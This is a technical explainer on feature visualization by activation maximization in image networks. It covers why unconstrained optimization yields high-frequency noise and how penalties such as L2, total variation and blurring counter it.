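# Regularization and image parameterization in optimization-based feature visualization

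## How an image is optimized to show what a network responds to

Feature visualization is a way to study a trained neural network by generating images. A researcher picks a part of the network, starts from an image of random noise, and changes the image in small steps so that the chosen part responds more strongly. The finished image is evidence about what that part detects, such as stripes, fur, or a dog's snout. Many papers call this procedure activation maximization. Researchers developed it on image classifiers and have since applied it to other kinds of models. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images, and *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applies it to a model that predicts activity in the human brain.

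Without further precautions, the procedure produces mostly fine-grained noise, and much of the technical work in the field tries to prevent this. The methods differ widely, but all of them modify the same short loop.

### Filters, channels and logits

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. It computes these scores through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the layer's input and compute a weighted sum at every position. One filter might give a high sum wherever there is a vertical edge. The next layer applies its own filters to those sums, so it can respond to arrangements of edges. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression in the classifier GoogLeNet from edges through textures and patterns to parts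 of objects.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) visualized a classifier with five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the other four with 256 each. Three fully connected layers followed, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below. The last had 1,000 outputs, one per class. The network was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection.

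A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given image. A channel is the set of units in a layer that apply the same filter at every position of the image, so the first layer of that network has 64 channels. A logit is the raw score for a class, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, do not build their later layers from sliding filters. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) therefore treats one hidden dimension, taken across all patches, as a channel.

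The gradient lists, for each color value of each pixel in an image, how much an activation would change if that value increased slightly. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient has 150,528 entries. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all of them in one backward pass.

### The loop

Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights. In feature visualization the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

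1. Fill an image x with random values.
2. Run x through the network and read off the objective s(x), the number to maximize, such as the mean activation of one channel.
3. Compute the gradient of s with respect to x.
4. Move every pixel a small distance along the gradient: x ← x + η · ∂s/∂x, where η is the step size.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the objective no longer rises or after a set number of steps.

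Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran 2,560 optimization steps for most of their images in *Feature Visualization*, while Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 and Bladon and Bent ran 3,000. The optimization climbs to a nearby maximum, which may not be the highest, so different starting noise can lead to different images.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method and named it activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They tried it on networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of natural photographs. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied it to a full ImageNet classifier and made images of whole classes, such as a dog breed or a fruit.

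Even the 2009 version contained a constraint. A unit in the first layer responds in proportion to its input, so an optimizer can raise the activation forever just by making the image more intense. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescaled the image after each step to the average overall size (the norm) of the training examples. Simonyan and colleagues replaced the rescaling with a penalty on the sum of squared pixel values. Their version is a case of a general form that covers nearly everything done since:

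maximize s(x) − λR(x), with x = g(z)

Here R is the regularizer, a quantity that is large for unwanted images, and λ sets its weight. The optimizer changes the numbers z, and the rule g turns them into an image. In the simplest case, λ is zero and z is the list of pixel values. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still states the problem as an objective minus λ times a regularizer.

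The formula has two places where a practitioner can intervene, and the loop offers another. The penalty R adds a second gradient to each step, pointing away from the unwanted images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that one can also skip the penalty's gradient and apply an operation r, such as a slight blur, to the image itself at every step:

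x ← r(x) + η · ∂s/∂x

This form admits operations that have no derivative at all.

Before each pass, the program applies a random shift, scaling or rotation τ to the image x, between g and the network. The gradient step then raises s(τ(x)) instead of s(x). Over many steps, this favors images that still have their effect on the network after such changes.

Changing the map g changes how each optimization step alters the image, while the objective stays the same. By the chain rule, the gradient for z is the pixel gradient multiplied by the derivatives of g, so the same pixel gradient can produce a very different step. If g can produce every image, the best image under the objective is unchanged, though the optimizer may arrive at a different one. If g is a generator network trained on real photographs, the search covers only images the generator can make.

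Bladon and Bent's study combines several of these parts. It optimizes images for TRIBE v2, which predicts responses at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the activations of V-JEPA 2, a video network. Both models stay frozen. The objective s is the mean predicted activation in one brain region minus the mean over the rest of the cortex. The penalty is the sum of squares of z, with λ set to 0.001, the smallest value at which they saw fine texture diminish. The map g turns a 64-by-64 grid of frequency coefficients into a 256-by-256-pixel image. When the objective targeted the brain's face-selective area, all five runs produced shapes resembling eyes, noses or mouths.

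### Choosing the objective

Olah and colleagues list the common choices. In the table, n is the layer, x and y are the position, z is the channel, and k is the class.

| Objective | Quantity to maximize | What the image brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layerₙ[x, y, z] | what excites one unit at one position |
| Channel | layerₙ[:, :, z], usually averaged | what excites a filter anywhere in the image |
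| Whole layer (DeepDream) | layerₙ[:, :, :]², summed | whatever the layer already responds to strongly |
| Logit | ℓₖ | evidence for class k |
| Probability | pₖ | evidence for class k relative to all other classes |

They used the channel objective for most of their own images, but other objectives are possible. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared single channels of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One raw channel gave a jumble of fur, eyes, noses and paws, while several autoencoder features gave recognizable subjects such as a human figure. A muddled image can therefore come from the choice of objective as much as from weak regularization. However, Szokalski and Modrzejewski also tuned the regularizers separately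 for the two kinds of target, so the objective may not explain the whole difference.

The choice between logits and probabilities has caused more argument. Softmax computes the probability of class k as

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

so pₖ rises when the logit ℓₖ rises, and also when the other logits fall. Take three classes with logits of 2 each, and hence probabilities of one third. An image that leaves the first logit at 2 and drives the other two down to −3 gives the first class a probability of about 0.99, with no added evidence for it. Simonyan and colleagues maximized logits for this reason, and their trials with probabilities gave poor pictures.

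Olah and colleagues also got better images from logits but were less sure why. They call the account above the standard explanation and set another beside it: perhaps it is just harder to optimize through the softmax. The algebra in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) supports this alternative. The gradient of the probability is

∂pₖ/∂x = pₖ · (∂ℓₖ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ · ∂ℓⱼ/∂x)

and the factor pₖ in front shrinks it toward zero whenever the class is improbable. At the start of a run on a 1,000-class network, with probability spread evenly, that factor is 0.001. Maximizing log pₖ removes the factor and leaves the bracket, and the 2016 experiments with this variant worked well.

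Olah and colleagues, however, tried an equivalent trick and found it no better than raw probabilities. Two differences may explain the conflict with the 2016 work, and both are probably part of the answer. That work searched through a generator trained on real images, and Olah and colleagues note that such strong regularization makes probabilities workable. They also generally used Adam, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient and so would cancel much of the shrinkage even without the logarithm. The logarithm doesn't address the standard complaint that the sum inside the bracket still rewards lowering the other logits. For images without a learned prior, the logit remains the safer default, and Zhu and Cangelosi chose it in 2025 on the standard grounds.

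An image optimized for the "hartebeest" logit is likely to excite the "impala" logit strongly too, as Nguyen and colleagues note, because the two antelopes look alike. Showing what distinguishes a class from similar ones requires an objective that takes those classes into account. Bladon and Bent had the same problem with adjacent brain regions, so they subtract the average over the rest of the cortex.

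### Optimized images and dataset examples

A simpler approach is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that most activate the chosen unit. These dataset examples are real and varied, but each photograph contains many things. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the picture alone does not show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that the search takes a lot of computation and that the collection may lack the informative images.

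Optimization can separate what causes an activation from what merely occurs alongside it. The image starts as noise, and nothing pushes the optimization to add an object, such as a branch, unless it raises the objective. In one layer of GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues found a channel whose top photographs suggested baseballs, while the optimized image suggested stripes. For another channel, the photographs suggested animal faces and the optimized image suggested snouts. Szokalski and Modrzejewski report a feature whose top dataset images shared no object or texture. The optimized images showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the dataset images also had this diagonal layout.

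The most convincing case comes from Nguyen and colleagues, because they also tested it on a real photograph. They optimized images to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch" and got branches with no birds. When they erased the bird from the photograph, the network still produced the caption.

Optimized images have weaknesses that photographs lack. An optimization run usually produces one extreme example, even when a unit responds to several things. The activation may also lie far outside the normal range. Szokalski and Modrzejewski drove the diagonal feature to 10.6, while its maximum in ordinary operation is 3 to 4. Such an image shows what activates a feature most strongly, which may not be what usually activates it. Hand-designed regularizers can also bias the image, as *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* warns. It is therefore sensible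 to look at optimized images and photographs side by side.

### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how often a pattern repeats across an image. In a photograph of a wood in winter, with a few broad trunks against a pale sky, the brightness changes slowly and only a handful of times from left to right, so the image is mostly low frequency. In summer, the leaves add high-frequency detail, with changes every few pixels. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) uses the same example of an image with large trunks and little leaf detail, which has its power concentrated at low frequencies. The highest-frequency pattern that a pixel grid can hold is a checkerboard of single pixels.

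The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each a set of smooth stripes with its own spacing and direction. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests lie. One complex number F(u, v) holds both, where u and v count the repeats along the two sides of the image. For an image of M by N pixels, the inverse transform adds the waves back together:

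f(x, y) = (1/MN) · Σᵤ Σᵥ F(u, v) · exp(2πi(ux/M + vy/N))

Converting between pixels and the coefficients F loses no information, so an optimizer can work on F instead of the pixels, with the inverse transform as the map g.

Natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies. *NFIG* (2025), a paper on image generation, gives the usual approximation that power, the square of the magnitude, falls off with frequency f as 1/f^α, with α around 2. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) measured this on 12,000 patches of natural photographs and found a slope close to −2 on logarithmic axes. A wave with ten times the frequency then has about a hundredth of the power. If this law held exactly in a 256 by 256 pixel image, about half the variation would come from waves that repeat no more than a dozen times across the image, which are under 1% of the waves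 available. The loop starts from independent random pixels, which spread their energy evenly over all the available waves.

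## Why unconstrained optimization produces high-frequency noise

Only part of the grain in a finished image comes from the random pixels the loop starts with. The gradient of an ordinary classifier also contains a good deal of fine texture, and every step adds more of it to the image. If the gradient consisted of broad, smooth shapes, enough steps would make the initial noise invisible.

### What the failed image looks like

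Optimizing an image for one channel without constraints produces fine patterns with no recognizable content. The channel responds very strongly to them, so the optimization has worked numerically. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah and colleagues, shows such images enlarged and reports that a long run also brings out some of what the channel detects in real images, but the fine patterns still dominate.

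The problem persists with newer models and targets. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studies concept activation vectors, directions in a layer's activations that represent concepts such as "boat" or "cat". Plain optimization toward these directions often produced high-frequency artifacts. Szokalski and Modrzejewski had the same problem with a diffusion model, and their search also produced values outside the range of the model's image decoder.

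A smaller learning rate mostly makes the optimizer take longer to reach the same kind of noisy image. Olah and colleagues tuned the learning rate carefully and still got noise. Each step adds η · ∂s/∂x to the image, so the learning rate η multiplies every Fourier component of the gradient by the same factor. If a two-pixel ripple is three times as strong in the gradient as some broad shape, it is three times as strong in the step too, whatever η is.

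Researchers have proposed three causes for the fine texture, and they could all operate at once. The network's architecture may add a grid pattern to the gradient. Many tiny pixel changes may add up to a large response. The network may also have learned to use patterns that people do not notice.

### Strides and pooling leave a grid in the gradient

Convolutional networks usually shrink the image as it passes through the layers. A layer can do this with a stride of 2, which moves its filter two positions at a time instead of one. During backpropagation, each output passes its gradient back to the inputs in its window, multiplied by the filter weights. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) points out that this can leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, because some inputs lie in more windows than others.

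Take a single row of pixels and a filter three pixels wide with equal weights. With a stride of 2, the first output covers pixels 0, 1 and 2, the next covers 2, 3 and 4, and the one after that covers 4, 5 and 6. Away from the edge, every even-numbered pixel lies in two windows and every odd-numbered pixel in one. If all outputs send back the same gradient, the pixels receive it in the proportions 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions, the counts for rows and columns multiply:

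| | Even column | Odd column |
|---|---|---|
| Even row | 4 | 2 |
| Odd row | 2 | 1 |

Some pixels therefore get four times the gradient of their diagonal neighbors, for no reason connected with the picture.

The one-dimensional pattern equals 1.5 + 0.5 · (−1)^i, where i is the pixel index. The constant term is smooth, but the other term flips sign at every pixel, which is the highest possible frequency. In two dimensions, such ripples carry 19% of the gradient's power, even when the signal coming back from the layer above is perfectly smooth. The ripples form a grid that stays in the same place from one step to the next, so the steps reinforce it unless the program shifts the image between them. Further layers with a stride of 2 can add coarser grids.

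Real filters do not have equal weights. If the three weights are a, b and c, even pixels receive a + c and odd pixels receive b, so the grid vanishes only if training makes a + c equal to b. A filter four pixels wide covers every pixel twice, but even pixels receive a + c and odd pixels b + d, so the grid can still appear. Image generators use the same operation in the forward direction to enlarge an image, and Odena and colleagues found that generators with even coverage still produced checkerboards, though milder ones.

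Max pooling, another common way to shrink the image, keeps only the largest value in each small window. During backpropagation, the input that had the largest value gets the window's whole gradient, so with two-by-two windows only one input in four receives any, at positions that depend on the image. Odena and colleagues believe this caused the less regular noise they saw alongside the checkerboards in DeepDream images. Average pooling instead gives each of the four inputs a quarter of the gradient.

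Odena and colleagues also showed that a grid pattern in the gradient can end up in images. They trained generators using the gradient from a discriminator, a second network that classifies images as real or generated. A discriminator with a stride of 2 in its first layer led to strong two-pixel artifacts in the generated images, while the artifacts were very mild with an ordinary first layer.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) made the most careful measurements, in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They computed the gradients of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, and summarized each gradient's spectrum by its slope. A steep downward slope means little high-frequency power, and a slope near zero means a lot. The slope jumped at each max-pooling operation. A ResNet-50 with untrained weights showed a similar trend, so the effect does not depend on anything the network has learned.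 Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the effect. A second architecture, VGG16, behaved similarly.

This is good evidence about gradients, but Muzellec and colleagues studied attribution maps, which show the pixels of a given photograph that influenced a classification. They did not run feature visualization, which adds up hundreds or thousands of gradients computed on images quite unlike photographs. They also found that a gradient without its high frequencies predicts the network's response to a small perturbation almost as well as the full gradient. This fits the idea that much of the texture is a by-product of the architecture. But the texture is still part of the true gradient, so an optimizer that follows the gradient will add it to the image.

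Uneven coverage and max pooling cannot be the whole cause. Some CLIP models, which match images with text, are vision transformers. They split an image into patches that do not overlap, so each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, and they have no max pooling. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) found that optimizing pixels directly on these models still produces noise. Muzellec and colleagues likewise report high-frequency contamination in a vision transformer. In 2017, Olah and colleagues called strides and pooling an important part of the cause and said that they did not fully understand the rest.

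### Many tiny changes add up to a large response

Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 color image. An ordinary image file stores each value in steps of 1/255 of the full range. Now change every value by one such step, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. With n inputs, a mean absolute weight m and a change of size ε, the output rises by

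ε · m · n = (1/255) · 0.01 · 150,528 ≈ 5.9

if m is 0.01. Nobody could see the change, and no single pixel contributes much, but all the contributions have the same sign. If the signs of the changes were random, the contributions would mostly cancel. With every weight at a size of 0.01, the output would typically move by only about 0.015. The gradient supplies the right signs immediately, while random noise has practically no chance of hitting on them.

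Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already reported them in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made the ImageNet classifier AlexNet label randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich" by using an optimizer to look for the smallest change that would do so. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2/255. They also found that a handwritten-digit classifier was still right 51% of the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but optimized changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

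Feature visualization runs nearly the same procedure as an adversarial attack, but it starts from noise instead of a photograph and doesn't have to keep the change small. If the optimizer moves every value from mid-gray to black or white, the unit in the example above gains about 750 instead of 5.9.

Goodfellow and colleagues supported their account with a simple attack that takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, which would be the best possible change if the network were linear. A step of 0.007 changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph. They also attacked a logistic regression model, which is a linear classifier, trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. A step of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This model has no strides or pooling, so a network can be vulnerable to such patterns even when its gradient has no grid pattern.

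The sum is correct, but whether 5.9 is large depends on the unit's usual output. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the usual output also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio between the two stays the same. To test this, they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, more than 50 times as many inputs, and trained a linear classifier at each size. The change per pixel needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the test images was about the same at both sizes.

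They also observe that the pattern that fools the logistic regression model consists of broad strokes and resembles an average 3 minus an average 7, while the pattern that fools GoogLeNet is fine-grained and doesn't resemble anything recognizable. This difference matters more for feature visualization because linear summation operates in both models, so it cannot explain why deep networks produce high frequencies.

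Deep networks are also less linear than the argument assumes. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) measured how the gradient changes along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, using small networks trained on digits and tiny photographs. These networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within a region and changes at its border. The line crossed many regions, and on average the gradient along it differed from the gradient at the start by more than 250%. This is a serious problem for the claim that one long linear step explains adversarial examples. It matters less for feature visualization, which computes a new gradient at every step and needs the network to be roughly linear only over each short step.

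Tanay and Griffin's own explanation accounts better for the high frequencies. They show that the boundary between two classes can tilt steeply along a direction in which the data barely vary, because the tilt reclassifies almost none of the data. In one of their calculations, the variance along that direction is a millionth of the variance along the other direction, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees reclassifies only 0.2% of the images. The tilt also leaves the boundary very close to the data, so a tiny step along the low-variance direction crosses it.

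Tanay and Griffin showed that linear classifiers can put large weights on directions in which the training data vary little. Photographs vary least at high spatial frequencies. If the result extends to deep networks, training does little to prevent large weights on fine patterns, and an optimizer free to leave the range of real images will add those patterns to the image. This extension to deep networks and spatial frequency is plausible but unproven.

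### Networks may use patterns that people do not notice

The fine patterns could also be useful to the network. Photographs of one class may share faint textures that help predict the label, and training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples work by altering predictive features of this kind. If they are right, a noisy visualization is a fairly accurate picture of something the network relies on.

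The main evidence comes from networks trained to resist such patterns. In adversarial training, the program first looks for the small change δ to each training image that does the most harm, and then adjusts the weights θ to classify the changed image correctly:

minimize over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the training loss and y is the correct label. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 in this way with ε = 3. They measured ‖δ‖ as the square root of the sum of squared changes, so a change spread evenly over all 150,528 values can alter each by about 2/255. They then maximized units in the layer just before the output, both in this robust network and in a standard ResNet-50. They used 200 steps of plain gradient ascent with no regularizer, starting from noise or a photograph.

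The standard network produced meaningless images, many of which still resembled the starting image. The robust network produced recognizable features, such as stripes or red limbs. One unit produced the same feature from different starting images, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that most activated the unit.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a robust ResNet-50 to generate images by maximizing the score of a chosen class for 60 steps. The images scored 259.0 on the Inception Score, which uses another classifier to rate generated images, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading generator. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones statistically, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suspect that their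 images partly act as adversarial examples on the classifier behind the Inception Score. They also drew their starting images from a distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, so the starting images already had some of its colors and layout. Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, which could start from plain noise, is therefore the better evidence about feature visualization.

Both networks that Engstrom and colleagues compared were ResNet-50s with the same strides and pooling, but only the non-robust one gave unreadable images. The learned weights must therefore largely determine whether fine patterns dominate the image, whatever grid the architecture puts into the gradient. Engstrom and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not report their spectra, so the robust network's images may still contain some excess of high frequencies.

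How adversarial training changed the network is less clear. The robust network classified 57.90% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 76.13% for the standard one. Accuracy would be expected to fall if the standard network had been using helpful patterns that the robust one had to give up, but adversarial training also sets a harder task, which could lower accuracy by itself. *MAGIC* (2022) reports two competing interpretations from earlier work: robust classifiers may learn more high-level features, or their gradients may stay closer to the space of realistic images. Another possibility comes from Sotoudeh and Thakur, who found that in their small networks, adversarial training reduced the number of linear regions along a path by up to a factor of five. A gradient then stays valid over a longer distance, which might make plain gradient ascent work better whatever features the network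 uses.

The experiments show that the noise depends on how the network was trained. They are consistent with the idea of unseen predictive patterns but do not prove it. They also do not provide a remedy for someone who wants to know what a channel in an ordinary classifier detects. Retraining the classifier would produce clear pictures, but of a different network, with different weights, different features and, in this case, an accuracy 18 percentage points lower.

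### The same network also accepts natural-looking images

Newer work shows that the result also depends on the path the optimization takes. Fort and Whitaker optimized images until CLIP's summary of the image, a list of 512 numbers, matched its summary of a text description. Optimizing the pixels directly produced noise. They then wrote the image as a sum of components at many resolutions, from a single color for the whole picture up to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and optimized all the components together for 100 steps, with random shifts and added pixel noise. With the same CLIP models and no retraining, this produced recognizable scenes, such as a volcanic eruption. The power of a generated image fell off with spatial frequency f roughly as 1/f², as it does in photographs.

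Representing the image as a sum of coarse and full-resolution components changes which images the optimizer reaches first, but it still allows noisy images because the full-resolution component can hold any pattern by itself. The gradient for one value in a coarse component is roughly the sum of the pixel gradients over a block. Fine ripples cancel in that sum while broad trends add up, so broad patterns change faster through the coarse components than through pixel-by-pixel steps.

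It is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from this. The random shifts and added noise also change the objective, and Fort and Whitaker say that neither these nor the multiple resolutions are sufficient alone. They show each part's contribution with example images, without measurements. They also found that some CLIP models produced particularly poor images for no obvious reason, so the result does not hold equally for every network. The result does establish that, for some ordinary networks, both noisy and natural-looking images can satisfy the objective.

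*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses a version of this method because images from an unconstrained search transfer poorly to other models. The paper's explanation is that such a search can exploit quirks of a single model. This seems to conflict with the idea of useful hidden patterns, since a pattern that truly helps to recognize a class should work on other networks too.

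The digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues suggest that both are partly true. They made adversarial examples for each of two small networks and tested them on the other. All the examples fooled the network they were made for. On the other network, one set caused an error rate of 6.6% and the other set 20.3%, while stronger random noise caused no errors. Some of what an optimizer finds therefore works on more than one network, but most of these examples fooled only the network they were made for.

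### From no constraint to dataset examples

Every remedy adds an assumption about what images should look like. Olah and colleagues place the remedies on a range from weak to strong. At the weak end, optimization is unconstrained. Penalties on high frequencies come next, followed by random transformations of the image and then learned priors, which are models trained on real images. At the strong end, dataset examples replace optimization.

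Optimization with little or no regularization produces noisy images. The advantage of an unconstrained image is that everything in it comes from the network or the random start, not from an outside idea of what looks natural. But it consists largely of patterns that rarely occur in photographs, so it reveals little about how the network responds to the images it was built for.

The drawback of strong regularization is misleading correlations, as with the bird and the branch. A generator trained on photographs can also introduce them by adding a branch because birds usually appear with one. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that a learned prior makes it difficult to separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study. Engstrom and colleagues make the same complaint about regularization in general, because once a researcher has built in a preference for attractive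 images, an attractive image is weaker evidence about the network.

No level of regularization avoids both problems, and the right level depends on the question. To find out what causes an activation, it makes sense to start with weak regularization and add constraints only until the image becomes readable. Bladon and Bent chose their penalty weight this way.

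## Penalizing and blurring high frequencies

The weakest constraints depend only on the pixel values of the image, so they require no photographs, second model or change to the network. A penalty also adds almost nothing to the running time, because the passes through the network take up nearly all of it. But real detail also consists partly of high frequencies, so a penalty on noise usually reduces sharpness somewhat, by an amount that depends on the formula.

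### The L2 penalty

Simonyan and colleagues used the penalty R(x) = ‖x‖², the squared L2 norm of the image after subtracting the average training image. They started from an image of zeros and added the average back at the end. With weight λ, the penalty's gradient is 2λx, so each step shrinks every pixel value by the same small fraction before adding the network's gradient. Many programs shrink the values directly by multiplying the image by 1 − γ at every step, and call this L2 decay or weight decay.

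Decay limits how large pixel values can grow. If the network's gradient stayed constant, each pixel would stop growing once the shrinkage at each step cancelled the gain, at about 1/γ times the size of one step. With γ = 0.01, the limit would be about 100 times the size of one step. This prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the image.

Penalizing the sum of squared pixel values does not separate noise from shapes. An image of 8 by 8 pixels whose left half is black (0) and whose right half is white (1) gets the same penalty as a checkerboard of single black and white pixels. Every pixel in both images differs from mid-gray by 0.5, so the sum of squares, measured from mid-gray, is 64 × 0.25 = 16 for both. Apart from a constant factor, the sum of squared pixel values equals the sum of the squared magnitudes of all the waves in the image, so the penalty treats every frequency alike.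 If the gradient contains too much fine ripple, the finished image will too, only with less contrast.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports results with and without L2 decay. Plain gradient ascent on class probabilities quickly produced unrecognizable images that the classifier labelled with over 99.99% confidence. With L2 decay at γ = 0.01, the average confidence was 98.6% and the images were somewhat more recognizable.

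### Total variation and its exponent

A penalty on differences between neighboring pixels does separate the checkerboard from the half-black image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used one for a related task called inversion, which looks for an image that produces the same activations in a layer as a given photograph. For one color channel, their penalty is

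R(x) = Σ [ (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² ]^(β/2)

where i is the row and j the column. With β = 1 this is the standard total variation, and with β = 2 it is the sum of squared differences.

The exponent determines how the penalty affects edges. The table uses a slightly simpler version of the penalty that sums horizontal and vertical differences separately, as TensorFlow's *total variation* function does for absolute differences. The ramp is the half-black image with its edge spread evenly over all eight columns.

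| 8 × 8 image | Squared pixel values, from mid-gray | Absolute differences (β = 1) | Differences to the power 1.5 | Squared differences (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp vertical edge | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Even ramp | 6.9 | 8 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Checkerboard | 16 | 112 | 112 | 112 |

The sharp edge has one difference of 1 in each of its eight rows, while the checkerboard has a difference of 1 between all 112 pairs of neighbors, so any of the three difference penalties would remove the checkerboard first. In the ramp, each row rises from 0 to 1 in seven steps of 1/7. The absolute differences add up to 1 per row, so the penalty with β = 1 is the same for an edge and a ramp. The squared differences add up to only 7 × 1/49 = 1/7 per row, so an optimizer can cut the squared penalty to a seventh by blurring the edge.

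Mahendran and Vedaldi still chose β = 2, because β = 1 left isolated bright or dark spikes in their images. Strides and pooling make a network more sensitive to some pixels than to others, and with β = 1, a large change to one sensitive pixel adds little to the penalty. Raising a 3 by 3 block of pixels by 1 adds 12, since the block has 12 borders with its surroundings. Raising a single pixel by 3 also adds 12, since it has 4 borders. If the network mainly responds to that one pixel, the spike produces three times the response for the same penalty. With squared differences, the block still adds 12 but the spike adds 36. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiments, β = 2 removed the spikes but left the image looking washed out. As an assumption about which images are likely, a penalty with an exponent below 1 fits the edges of real photographs better, but it makes the spikes worse.

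Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, applied the same penalties to activation maximization. They found that β = 1.5 also removed the spikes, though they kept 2 as the default. They also used a penalty on the sixth power of each pixel's magnitude, which hardly affects ordinary values but is 64 times as large for a pixel with twice the typical magnitude. A fixed limit on pixel values was not enough by itself because pixels tended to collect at the limit. They divided each term by its typical value in a reasonable image, so that all terms were near 1. This let them use almost the same settings for three networks and for older hand-designed image descriptors.

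Papers use the name "total variation" for different formulas, so a weight copied from one paper may not suit another implementation. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that their version with β = 2 is really a quadratic norm. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) uses the name for squared differences that include diagonal neighbors, with a weight of 0.01. The same weight on a sum of absolute differences would have a different effect, since squaring makes small differences much smaller and large ones larger. Whether the program sums or averages over pixels matters just as much, because in a 224 by 224 image the choice changes the effective weight by a factor of about 50,000.

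### Why blurring acts as a penalty

A Gaussian blur, applied to the image at every step in place of a penalty, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve of width σ. It multiplies a wave of frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by

h(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

and leaves its phase alone. With σ = 1 pixel, a wave at 0.5 cycles per pixel, the finest the grid can hold, shrinks to about 0.007 of its strength. A wave at 0.05 cycles per pixel, which repeats every 20 pixels, keeps about 0.95. The loop repeats the blur, however, and after ten steps the broad wave is down to about 0.61 unless the gradient renews it.

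Writing the update for a single wave shows how this amounts to a penalty. If X is the wave's coefficient in the image and G its coefficient in the network's gradient, one step gives

X ← h(f)·X + ηG = X + η·[ G − ((1 − h(f))/η)·X ]

The bracket is the gradient of the objective minus an L2 penalty on that wave:

s − ½ Σ λ(f)·|X(f)|², with λ(f) = (1 − h(f))/η

apart from a constant that depends on how one scales the Fourier transform. *Feature Visualization* states the same equivalence in words. Ordinary L2 decay uses one weight for all waves, while blurring uses a weight that rises with frequency.

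With a steady gradient, a wave's amplitude settles where the loss from blurring equals the gain from each step, at 1/(1 − h) times the size of one step. For σ = 1, the fine wave never grows beyond about one step's worth, while the broad wave builds up to about 21 steps' worth. Broad shapes can therefore build up even though they lose some strength at each step, as long as the gradient keeps favoring them in the same place, but fine patterns cannot.

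For low frequencies, 1 − h(f) is close to 2π²σ²f², so the weight grows with the square of the frequency, as it does for the sum of squared neighbor differences. A gentle blur therefore has nearly the same effect as the difference penalty with β = 2. Both soften edges because a sharp edge is a sum of waves of all frequencies, and both suppress the highest ones.

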